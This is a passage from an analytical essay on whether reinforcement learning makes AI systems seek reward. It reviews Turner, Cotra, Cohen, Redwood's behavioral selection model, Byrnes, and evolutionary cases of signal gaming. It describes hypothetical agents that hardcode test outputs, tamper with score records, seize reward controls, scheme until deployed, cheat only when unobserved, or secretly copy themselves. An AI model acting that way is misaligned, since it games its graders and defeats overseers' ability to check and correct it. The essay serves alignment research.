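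Turner's example of the red goal starts from the same coincidence. When reward, the goal and redness always occur together, Turner infers that training gives no special push towards caring about reward. Cohen and his co-authors infer that an agent with any doubt about what its reward depends on has reason to pull the candidates apart. Their conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
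2. When it plans under uncertainty, it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. Experiments that would separate this hypothesis from the intended one are cheap according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
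6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Turner mainly rejects the premise that an agent chooses actions for the reward it predicts, which is true of the idealised agent by construction. Cohen places the disagreement in the first assumption, since an agent that isn't trying to get reward has little need for theories about where reward comes from. But an agent could have such a theory and not act on it, like the trash robot that leaves its button alone. That robot could lose a lot from a test that might rewrite its goals, which also counts against the fourth assumption.

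The last two assumptions imply that the agent could take control of its reward and keep it. Turner's argument can hold even if both are true. His essay quotes Quintin Pope, who helped develop its ideas, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Both sides could therefore expect an AI to seize control of its reward, though for different reasons.

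Cohen replies to Turner's side with a thought experiment about an agent that must learn quickly. The agent is given one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early plays to find out what raises the score and the later ones to raise it. Cohen concludes that a policy that does well across many such settings must be able to optimise reward deliberately, and that it would try this strategy elsewhere after finding it useful there. The argument is convincing for agents that see their reward while they act, like Gwern's network with the two levers, but less so for coding agents, which usually don't. The thought experiment also can't show whether a strategy learned on games would spread to other work, because that depends on how the network generalises.

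Cohen also accepts that the third assumption can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards can explain its rewards as rewards for winning. The rival explanation is far more complicated because it involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen doubts that this protection extends to agents that do economically useful work in the real world. It would probably be weak for a coding agent, whose environment consists of computers, files and test scripts.

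### One patch, several motives

Cotra and Cohen both reason from what would earn the most reward to what a system will want. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, the *behavioral selection model*. It treats a trained AI as driven by "cognitive patterns", such as motives or habits of reasoning, and asks which patterns cause their own selection. The answer comes from a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent, a simplified version would be:

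pattern → patch → tests pass → reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences behaviour in deployment → long-run effects

A pattern is *fit* if the actions it leads to during training make it likely to have influence in deployment, when people use the system for real work. In the model, fit patterns fall into groups according to where their goals lie in the graph.

*Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment or at something just before it in the graph, such as reward. *Schemers* want influence in deployment as a means to some long-run effect. A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour on the training tasks. These motives are mostly for things early in the graph, such as passing tests or pleasing the user.

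All three can respond to the calendar bug by writing the line that singles out 1900. The fitness-seeker writes it because it will score well, the schemer because an AI that scores badly may not be deployed, and the kludge because copying expected outputs has worked before. The patches are identical and earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour one motive over the others.

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, simulated this situation. Its toy model contains an ineffective motive, an aligned one and a misaligned one. The aligned and misaligned motives lead to success on the training task equally often, but only the aligned one still does so elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of these two motives had indistinguishable success rates throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned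 motive behaved well outside it.

Chance can lead training to favor one of two equally rewarded options, even when both start out equally common. When Geodesic estimated each update from a small sample of attempts, as real training does, one such option became far more common than the other, and which one did so depended on the early samples. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced this variation.

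The motives matter because they lead to different behaviour once circumstances change. A competent reward-seeker with access to the software that records scores has a reason to use it, even if nothing similar came up in training. A kludge tuned to the training tasks probably has no motive that applies in that situation. A schemer may behave well until it can do something more ambitious. If selection on behaviour does not determine which of these motives a system ends up with, something else about training must, and the main candidate is that some motives are useful on more tasks.

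### Why varied training might favour a general motive

Turner acknowledged in 2022 that every task in a broad curriculum could strengthen a motive like "do what the grader rewards", whereas only the tasks where it applies would strengthen a narrow habit. *Physics of RL*, an essay prompted by cases where real models began to reason about reward, presents a toy model of this effect.

The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let q be the probability of reasoning about reward, S the average reward when the agent does so, and L the average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls L the *local skill* because it comes from habits that may not carry over to other tasks. The expected reward in one environment (a task, or a family of similar tasks) is

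R = qS + (1 − q)L

Training can change all three quantities. The essay expresses each as a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If u, v and w are the numbers underlying q, S and L, gradient ascent on R in a single environment gives

du/dt = q(1 − q)(S − L)

dv/dt = a · q · S(1 − S)

dw/dt = b · (1 − q) · L(1 − L)

The constants a and b, called *learnabilities*, set how quickly each skill improves. Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, so local habits have a large advantage at the start, when almost every attempt relies on them. Reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward than the local habits do.

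Suppose S is 0.9, L is 0.5, b is 1, and the agent begins by reasoning about reward once in 1,000 attempts. In a single environment, by the time the local skill reaches 0.9, reward-seeking has lost its advantage and its share has grown by only about 0.2% of its initial value.

Now suppose there are n such environments, each with its own local habits, while the tendency to reason about reward carries over fully from one to another. Every environment reinforces that tendency, so it grows n times as fast, while the local habits grow no faster than before. If reward-seeking starts at one in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 570 environments for it to reach half of all attempts by the time the local habits catch up. If it starts at one in 10,000, it takes about 5,700. Because a tendency that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments, plotting the number of environments against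 the starting rarity on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The simulations in *Physics of RL* also show a roughly straight line.

The essay finds two ways for reward-seeking to win in a single environment. It can start with higher skill, as long as the local habits don't improve too fast, or it can improve fast enough to win from an equal start. Adding more environments of the same kind works like raising the learning rates. If reward-seeking skill transfers much better than local skill, reward-seeking will usually win given enough environments.

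The essay also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another. Each is a point in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments shrinks with the distance between them. Reward-seeking still becomes more common as the number of environments grows, as long as it helps on average and transfers no worse than direct skill. The number of environments at which it becomes dominant means little, because the simulation rescales distances to keep that number manageable.

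These results depend on strong assumptions, most of which the essay acknowledges. The model assumes that an attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, that the effects of different environments add up, and that both routes can eventually reach a perfect score. It also assumes that getting better at the task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. This is unrealistic, because an agent that wants to pass hidden tests for a compiler still has to know how to write one. Letting that skill carry over would make reward-seeking easier to learn. The model trains on all environments at once, although the essay reports similar results with tasks of increasing difficulty. The essay proposes testing the results on small language models by fine-tuning them so that reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, then varying the number of environments.

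Readers raised two further objections. The first was that reward-seeking requires extra reasoning. If it depends on local skill in every environment anyway, the agent might do better to develop that skill and skip the reasoning. The second was that many abilities, such as arithmetic, generalise well without being reward-seeking.

The second objection applies to motives too. Nothing in the equations represents the agent thinking about reward, so S could equally be the average reward of an agent that tries to do what the user wants, a motive that also applies to novels, proofs and compilers. By itself, task variety therefore favours general motives over narrow ones, but not reward-seeking over helpfulness. Reward-seeking has the advantage only if, as Cotra assumes, graders make predictable mistakes, so that trying to please the grader earns more reward than trying to help.

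### Reward-seekers have close relatives

Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) that even if training favours a general motive aimed at selection, that motive need not be the desire for reward. People find reward-seeking plausible because it is a single goal that applies everywhere and leads directly to well-rewarded behaviour, but several closely related goals have the same properties.

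The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. An agent might instead care about the *return* on its current action, meaning the rewards that come after it, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Basic policy gradient methods strengthen an action according to its return, so return affects selection more directly than reward does. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting (γ = 1), every action's return then equals that reward, so agents that aim at return behave the same as agents that aim at reward. The two kinds of agent behave differently when actions in the same episode receive different credit, either because developers score them separately or because of quirks in the algorithm. An agent that cares only about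 its current action might also find it harder to take over, since a takeover rarely takes just one action and the agent has no direct interest in whether its next action succeeds.

An *influence-seeker* wants to be the pattern that controls the AI's behavior in deployment, and will give up reward to achieve this. Mallen uses an "honest test" to show how it differs from a reward-seeker. Developers give an AI complete control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it what they are doing. An ideal reward-seeker sets its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers may then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker behaves well so that the developers will deploy it.

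The test works only if the AI believes the offer is honest, but to the AI an honest offer may look much like a trap. Training against the reward-seekers that fail such tests could also make matters worse, by leaving influence-seekers, schemers and those reward-seekers that have learned to distrust the offer.

Mallen gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to keep in mind that it wants to score well only for the sake of a distant goal. If training never requires that extra reasoning, the AI may lose it and come to want only to score well. Mallen acknowledges that the argument also counts against influence-seekers, since their readiness to sacrifice reward may never be useful in training either. Developers' safety evaluations might preserve that readiness, but they would preserve scheming in the same way.

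Mallen thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers of any kind will appear, and expects AIs' real motives to be mixed. In one of the essay's examples, an AI thinks of itself as a helpful assistant that does what users intend, but training has shifted its idea of what they intend towards whatever earns reward. This AI would act like a reward-seeker in most situations, but it might stop if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

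### Simplicity, counting and habits learned first

Arguments about which of several equally fit motives a system will learn often appeal to simplicity. The simplicity that affects training is how easily a motive can be encoded in the network's weights, not how briefly it can be put in English. To act on "get high reward", a network needs a way to work out what the grader will accept for a sonnet, a proof and a bug report. The motive may add little if the network already has that knowledge for other purposes, but otherwise a habit of copying expected outputs could be simpler to encode.

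Counting arguments have a similar problem, because they work only if training picks goals more or less at random. If it did, schemers should be the most common result, since almost any long-term goal would give a capable AI a reason to score well in training, and there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. By the same reasoning, image-recognition networks would never learn anything useful, because the vast majority of functions that fit a set of training images label new images wrongly. But trained networks usually label new images well. An argument about motives therefore needs some account of which solutions training tends to find.

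Turner suggests in a footnote that training updates most easily extend concepts a network already uses. Someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from all large furry animals. When a language model earns reward by passing a test, the update might extend the concept "satisfy the grader", but it might equally extend "make the tests pass" or "finish what the user asked for". The result depends more on which concept the model was using at the time than on which is shortest to state.

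Habits learned early have an advantage. Among equally rewarded strategies, ordinary policy gradients favour the one that starts out more common, and a pretrained model probably has many ways of doing a task without thinking about its grader. Geodesic suggests that several motives may share the credit for one action, so there may be no single reason behind a code patch. If so, a motive that sometimes leads to defection accounts for good behaviour slightly less well than an honest motive does, and training could slowly shift weight to the honest one.

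Habits learned first are more likely to be replaced when another behavior earns more reward. In the worked example, honest work spread first and then hardcoding replaced it. Geodesic found the same order in simulations of ordinary policy gradients when the hack started out rare enough. A reward-seeker that scores slightly higher than a kludge could replace it in the same way.

How often training can replace old habits with reward-seeking depends on whether developers keep adding tasks on which those habits fail. The policy learns nothing from problems that every attempt passes. If a coding agent's kludge of habits passes every test in training, then training has no way to replace it with reward-seeking, even if reward-seeking would do much better on tasks the agent has never seen.

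## What each view implies about a gameable signal

The two views disagree about whether training produces a bundle of reinforced habits or a reward-seeker. The grader's signal can be gameable or perfect in either case, which gives four combinations. Real systems are probably mixtures, but the pure cases make it easier to see what a better grader would achieve.

### Four coding agents

Suppose four companies each train a coding agent on thousands of bug reports. Two grade patches with ordinary unit tests, and the other two use a grader that returns 1 exactly when a patch is correct. A customer then asks each agent to fix a bug in a calendar program, providing either a bug report and a few tests or only the bug report.

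| Agent | In training | In use, with the customer's tests | In use, with no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits, gameable signal | Hardcodes expected outputs more and more often | Hardcodes when the task resembles training, even if that no longer pays | Has no outputs to copy, so mostly writes ordinary code, though it may patch only the year in the bug report |
| Habits, perfect signal | Fixes bugs properly | Fixes familiar bugs properly but may misapply a habit to unfamiliar ones | Much the same as with tests |
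| Reward-seeker, gameable signal | Works out what the tests check and exploits the gaps that pay | Looks for gaps in the new tests too, including kinds it never met in training | Depends on whether it believes something is scoring it |
| Reward-seeker, perfect signal | Fixes bugs properly because nothing else pays | Looks for gaps in the customer's tests | Depends on whether it believes something is scoring it |

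The agent in the last row would look flawless throughout training. But its company can't supply every customer with the perfect grader, and a customer who checks the agent's work with three tests gives it a way to score that it didn't have in training.

A reward-seeker's behavior is hard to predict when nothing seems to be grading it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggest that it may act as though it were still in training. If the company keeps training the agent on the work it does for customers, then it really is still in training. Such an agent might do careful work almost everywhere and cut corners only where it was sure that nobody would check.

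Habits learned under a perfect signal fail differently, when the agent applies them where they don't fit. The Julian calendar, which some Orthodox churches still use, has a leap year every four years without exception, so a program for it should treat 1900 as a leap year. An agent that has learned to add the Gregorian rule, which skips most century leap years, could break this program while trying only to do good work.

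Replacing the gameable grader changes what the habit-driven agent does for customers, but it changes the reward-seeker's behaviour only in training. So the quality of the training signal matters more directly for everyday behaviour if Turner is right about what training produces than if Cotra is.

However, the comparison holds the type of learner fixed, and the grader also affects which type training produces. Reward-seeking scores higher than sincerely trying to help only where the grader makes predictable mistakes. A perfect grader would remove that advantage but would not penalise reward-seeking, so training could still produce a reward-seeker by chance or because pretraining had made the motive common.

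### Turner's chisel

*Reward is not the optimization target* ends by recommending that researchers stop looking for "outer objectives" (training scores meant to express what people want) that are safe to maximise, and instead ask what kind of thinking each reward strengthens. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner (2022) develops this advice into an argument against a common two-step plan for safe AI. The plan is to write a score so precise that even a superhuman maximiser couldn't game it, then train an AI to care only about that score. Turner thinks both steps are extremely hard and unnecessary.

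If an AI cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans, rather than diamonds themselves, it will prefer a plan that fools the evaluator into expecting more. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluator would be fooled by some plan, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent AI would be searching through them. Researchers haven't managed to write an ungameable objective even for making diamonds, or for duplicating a single strawberry and then doing nothing else, and Turner concludes that such an objective is the wrong thing to look for.

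On this account, reward is a tool for shaping a system, so it doesn't have to define the desired behavior accurately. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. Lifting its paws isn't the whole trick, but rewarding it still helps the dog learn to stand.

Turner's main evidence is people. Human reward circuitry is easy to game. A 1986 journal article describes a woman with chronic pain who could switch on an electrode in her brain with a button, and who discovered that the stimulation was intensely pleasurable. Over the next two years she often spent whole days pressing the button, ignoring her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Yet most people with the same kind of circuitry grow up to care about their families, their friends and their dogs. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save others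 isn't maximising reward. Turner infers that the only process known to have produced human values used a gameable signal.

This is good evidence that a gameable signal need not ruin a learner, but much weaker evidence that gameability makes no difference. The woman found a loophole and it took over her life, while most people never get near one, so their values may survive partly because the loophole is hard to reach. Turner's advice to keep the reward button away from an immature agent rests on the same assumption. Turner also argues that the reward hardly matters once an AI is smart enough to set its own learning rate to zero, and that developers should therefore concentrate on the early and middle parts of training. That advice makes little sense unless the signal matters during those parts.

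### Learning not to get caught

If reward shapes an AI system without becoming its goal, a loophole still changes which behavior training reinforces. In the worked example, changing the reward for hardcoding was enough to determine whether nearly all patches were honest or nearly all were hardcoded.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that loopholes teach something broader than hardcoding. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outside observer could see, such as the agent's actions and the state of the world. Unit tests, human ratings and most reward models all qualify. With such a reward, punishing an agent for cheating looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. No grader catches everything, so training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow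 the rules", and Byrnes expects the first policy to win.

An example shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose honest patches earn 0.7 on average, as before, and a hardcoded patch earns 1 if the reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise. If the reviewer catches 80% of hardcoded patches, an agent that always hardcodes earns only 0.2 on average. But an agent that can tell which cases the reviewer would miss, and hardcodes only in those, earns 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. If the reviewer catches 99%, the selective agent earns 0.703, which is still more than the 0.7 it would earn by always writing honest patches.

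The difference in speed is large, though. If selective cheating starts in one attempt in 1,000 and the rest are honest, then under the replicator equation it reaches half of all attempts at k ≈ 115 with the weaker reviewer and k ≈ 2,300 with the stronger one. Hardcoding in the original example had taken over by k = 20. A typical penalty on drifting from the starting model might stop training at the equivalent of k = 10, when selective cheating would still account for under 0.2% of attempts in both cases. So Byrnes seems right about which way an imperfect grader pushes, but a good enough grader can make the push too weak to matter for a given amount of training.

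Byrnes's argument is mainly about future systems that learn as brains do. Byrnes thinks tight limits on how far the weights can move would prevent such systems from learning anything impressive. Byrnes agrees that today's training from human feedback doesn't produce schemers, but for other reasons: it adds little to a model's abilities, and its short-term focus gives the model less reason to seek power over the long run. Byrnes would extend the argument to language models only if most of their competence came to depend on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

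Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the agent wanting reward. The agent may sincerely want to write a good scientific paper and still benefit from secretly copying itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power and help with the paper. People who accept Turner's account of reinforcement therefore can't dismiss Byrnes's worry just because reward isn't the agent's goal.

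Developers could try setting traps, situations in which cheating looks safe but isn't, and punishing agents that fall for them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail but still wants to leave, so if a riot later leaves the gate open with a bus waiting outside, he gets on the bus.

The comparison favours Byrnes's conclusion because the prisoner wanted to be free before any guard punished him. An AI's wants, by contrast, come partly from training, which also teaches it what it can get away with. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a more hopeful possibility, in which an agent is caught using a hack a few times early in training, stops trying it, and so never discovers the subtle version that would have been rewarded. Whether this happens depends on how early the punishment comes and how much the agent explores afterwards.

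"Follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception, but that won't prevent an agent from learning the exception if training supplies evidence for it. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

A grader that caught every cheat would provide no such evidence. The selective cheat and the honest policy would earn the same reward, so training would no longer favour the selective cheat, but it wouldn't favour the honest policy either. The two would still behave differently under a weaker grader.

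### No ground truth

*AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most forceful case for treating the contrast as decisive. Several items concern the reward itself. When people generate a reward, a high value may mean that the AI did what they wanted, but it may also mean that the AI deceived them or replaced them with something that sends high rewards. Better sensors don't solve the problem, because nobody knows of a function of a webcam's images that is high only when the people outside the picture are safe.

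Like Cotra, Yudkowsky expects human raters to make predictable mistakes. An AI that learned their ratings perfectly would learn the mistakes too, and one that maximised the ratings would seek out cases that raters get wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently powerful AI optimising for human ratings would kill everyone.

Mathematical work supports the premise that proxies are rarely safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that leaving things out of the true reward usually doesn't produce such a proxy. For example, if the test checks only 1900, a patch that fixes 1900 and breaks 2024 raises the score but makes the calendar worse.

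A small error can be enough to cause misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent in a world with three states. The agent earns nothing in the first state while it waits for a chance to move to the second, and it loses 1 point when it moves. From the second state it can go on to the third, where it earns a large number of points before returning to the first.

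Suppose the prize is worth 100 points and the chance of leaving the first state is 1% per step. A full loop then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the people writing the reward function value the second state as a step towards the prize, and mistakenly assign it +5 instead of −1. Under this reward function, looping earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the second state earns 5, so an agent that maximises it stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect when the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that a standard method of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this confusion, because people often choose things for what they lead to.

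The example is deliberately unforgiving, and its result concerns the best policy for the wrong reward, whatever motive produces that policy. Training could lead either a bundle of habits or a reward-seeker to stay in the second state. A three-state world can't represent an agent that leaves training and meets a new situation, which is where the two kinds of learner behave differently.

The contrast would be decisive only if a perfect signal also made training go well, and Yudkowsky denies this too. *AGI Ruin* argues that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't create an AI that keeps pursuing that function in new circumstances. Its example is that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet they use contraception. The CoinRun agent failed in the same way on a smaller scale.

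*AGI Ruin* also offers an explanation, which is that contact with reality corrects an agent's beliefs but not its goals. An agent with a false belief about how Python handles dates will make wrong predictions and get corrected. A goal that fits every training example but fails elsewhere is never corrected, because all the corrections happen in training. If this is right, an ungameable signal would improve an agent's competence more than its aims.

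Turner and Yudkowsky both doubt that training on a good score would produce an AI that wants what the score measures, but they disagree about how bad that is. Turner expects AI systems to learn many values at once, and thinks people survive as long as values compatible with human ones strongly influence what those systems do. Yudkowsky thinks that a goal that is only approximately right becomes lethal once a powerful enough AI pursues it. Neither position depends much on whether the original signal was gameable.

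### Whether any signal is perfect

Byrnes used winning a board game such as Go as an example of a reward that coincides with the goal. But a training process can only use a record of the win, which is a number that a program writes to a computer's memory after checking the board. A player that could change this number would not need to play well. AlphaZero could only place stones, so the difference between winning and the recorded number never mattered.

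Whether a signal is perfect depends on both the grader and what the agent can do. Tests that check every year from 1 to 9999 may be perfect for an agent that can edit only the calendar program, but gameable if the agent can also edit the tests. Developers keep giving agents more tools, wider network access and longer tasks, so a grader can become gameable even if no one changes it.

One response is to grade what happens inside the agent. Byrnes thinks human social instincts work this way, because the brain directly rewards or punishes certain thoughts, and he has more hope for such rewards than for behaviourist rewards. Yudkowsky objects that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that the detector misses. Mallen and Shlegeris are somewhat more optimistic because an agent probably has little deliberate control over its low-level computations and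 would struggle to fake them, although training might still happen to produce changes that fool the detector.

Natural selection has no such weak point at any level of capability, because a gene can't spread by altering a record of how far it has spread. This is the strongest version of the contrast with AI training, but it concerns only tampering. Even an untampered signal doesn't determine what goals the learner will develop.

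### Where to spend the effort

The dispute matters in practice because work on graders competes for time and money with work on how training generalises. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish two ways to help the intended motives survive training. Developers can change what training rewards so that it matches the intended behaviour, for example by using sturdier tests and holding some checks out of training. Or they can change the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour counts as following them, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. This technique leaves loopholes in the training signal open and is meant to control what the agent learns from exploiting them.

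Developers can do more to improve grading than write better tests. Some tasks are impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing or a test demands a wrong answer, so an agent can score only by cheating. Developers could let the agent appeal instead, for example by pointing out the missing file, which another program can check. To discourage frivolous appeals, they could make the agent state the probability that its appeal will succeed and penalise it by the square of its error. An agent making a groundless appeal would lose 0.81 if it stated a 90% chance of success, but only 0.01 if it stated 10%. Developers could also reward an agent separately for confessing to a hack, keep an archive of past hacks for the grader to consult, and audit a random sample of attempts that everyone had approved.

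The result would resemble a legal system, with courts of appeal and rules of evidence. Someone would still have to judge the last appeal, and that judge could make mistakes. But developers would benefit even from an imperfect system if cheating were usually harder than fixing the bug.

Turner would put the effort into predicting and controlling how a network generalises from the rewards it gets, which *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* treats as the bottleneck. If developers could do that, Turner wouldn't care what the loss function looked like. They can't yet, which is a reason to keep improving graders. The four cases suggest that better training graders should help a lot with an agent made of habits, and may stop a reward-seeker from emerging. Once an agent already seeks reward, better training graders do little for the customer with three tests.

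### Predictions that differ

Researchers can test whether gameability matters at all by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, repairing the grader for only one of them, and comparing how honestly the copies report their work or how often they sabotage someone else's. They can test whether gameability alone determines how well a model behaves by looking for a model whose behavior gets worse under a grader that never rewards a hack, or for one that exploits a gameable grader and still behaves well elsewhere, perhaps because the developers changed how it interpreted the exploit.

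Changing what an agent believes about its grader can help distinguish habits from reward-seeking. If an agent learns that the grader now favours short patches, a reward-seeker should start writing short patches, while an agent acting on habit should mostly carry on as before. An agent that wants to please people might also switch, taking the grader's preference as a hint about theirs, so the test works best when the user has explicitly asked for something else. Habits and reward-seeking should also lead to different behaviour when new kinds of loophole appear. An agent acting on habit should produce hacks that resemble the ones training rewarded, whereas a competent reward-seeker should tamper with the record of its score if it expects to gain by it.

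*Physics of RL* predicts that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. Variety also favours a general motive to help, so the increase in reward-seeking should be much larger when the graders are gameable than when they are nearly perfect. An experiment that varied only the number of tasks could not detect this difference.

Evolution provides a separate test of the original contrast. If a computed score is what causes gaming, animal breeders and engineers who evolve programs should regularly get high scores without the traits they wanted. Programs that only copy themselves and compete should have no score to exploit, though they may still evolve in ways that surprise their builders.

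## Evidence from natural, artificial and digital selection

Selection has many times produced grasses and short self-copying programs that game a signal, though neither wants anything. Gaming a signal therefore doesn't require a desire for it. In some cases, it is fairly clear what would have happened without the signal.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, evolves digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete to survive. An organism that performs certain computing tasks gets to run its code faster, so it copies itself faster. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations. To isolate it, he had to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster.

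Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then, to his confusion, began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They seemed not to replicate in the test, so the system did not delete them, and in their normal environment they replicated faster than their parents.

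Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and surviving to benefit from it later. Ofria finally solved the problem by removing the separate test, where organisms could behave differently. He instead tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

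The organisms were already under pressure to replicate quickly. Without the check, faster mutants would have spread, and halting on particular inputs would not have helped them. The check added pressure to look slow, which changed how the organisms behaved on the test inputs and how often they performed the tasks.

Byrnes predicted that imperfect graders would teach agents to follow the rules except where they could get away with breaking them. Ofria's organisms evolved that pattern without any concept of rules or tests. So a system that behaves well under test and badly elsewhere isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

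*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar process in AI development, where models inherit traits from earlier models and developers use alignment tests to select among them. In most of the simulated cases, deceptive models that scored highly but had low true value took over. Only a combination of better evaluators and tests that adapted over time raised the population's fitness and true value while reducing its share of deceptive beliefs. Ofria's better test inputs weren't enough on their own either. However, the simulation assumes that deceptive beliefs can arise by mutation and pass from model to model, so it can't show how often real training creates them.

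### Programs that passed their tests without working

The GenProg system repairs faulty software by evolution. It varies the code, runs human-written tests, and gives more offspring to the versions that pass more tests. This is close to the calendar example, except that GenProg has no language model to suggest patches.

MIT Lincoln Lab tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

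Both of these are specification gaming, but another experiment produced reward tampering. The researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

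In the worked example, the coding agent never tampered with its grader because it never tried to. GenProg made changes blindly, yet it found a way to tamper with its grader because a single deletion was enough. How much a system must understand about its grader to tamper with it therefore depends partly on how well people have protected the grader.

The program that deleted the files gained little advantage, because selection can't favour any program once they all have perfect scores. Similarly, a coding agent learns nothing from a bug that all 16 of its patches fix. Tampering that raised only the tampering program's own score would spread much better.

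In all these experiments, the tests checked code that varied. Without the tests, GenProg would have had no basis for selecting one version over another, so it would have produced neither cheats nor, except by luck, repairs. Lehman and colleagues report that improving the check, by updating the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours, eventually produced properly repaired programs in each case. This is what one would expect of a learner without desires, since it has no reason to look for gaps in the next grader.

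Lehman and colleagues chose these anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the anecdotes don't show how often digital evolution games its fitness function. Still, they think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they meant to.

### A weed that came to look like rice

Rice farmers in Asia have traditionally weeded their paddies by hand, pulling up any plant that stands out. *Hiding in plain sight*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how this affected barnyard grass, one of the world's worst agricultural weeds. The common form sprawls along the ground and usually has red stems. Another form specialises in rice fields and, like rice, grows upright with green stems.

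Researchers compared the genomes of the two forms and found that the mimic evolved from the ordinary grass in the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago. Its tillers, or side shoots, grow at a smaller angle, so its seedlings look like rice seedlings. Selection had acted on parts of the genome that contain 87 genes probably related to the plant's architecture, including *LAZY1*, a key gene for tiller angle. The timing fits the region's farming history. The population was growing quickly, and a new variety of rice allowed two harvests a year, so farmers may have weeded more intensively.

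Here farmers checked the plants by eye, and the plants varied in shape and colour. The United States roughly shows what happens without that check. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there, but the mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, suspects this is because American rice farmers use machines, which don't select for weeds that look like rice. This is a plausible guess rather than an experimental result, since the mimic could also have failed to spread for other reasons, such as too few of its seeds arriving.

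The farmers wanted rice paddies without weeds, but they removed the plants that looked like weeds, so weeds that looked like rice could survive. A signal becomes gameable when someone selects on one thing in order to get another, whether they judge by eye or use a program such as a unit test.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones. They argue that evolution becomes less like natural selection as intelligent agents direct it more. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for traits such as docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

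The comparison with domestication seems fair, but it has limits. Farmers bred rice for traits they wanted, but in the same fields they also unwittingly bred a weed that was harder to find. Developers who select for docile AI systems will get systems that look docile to them, but these systems may or may not be docile.

### Can anything game reproduction?

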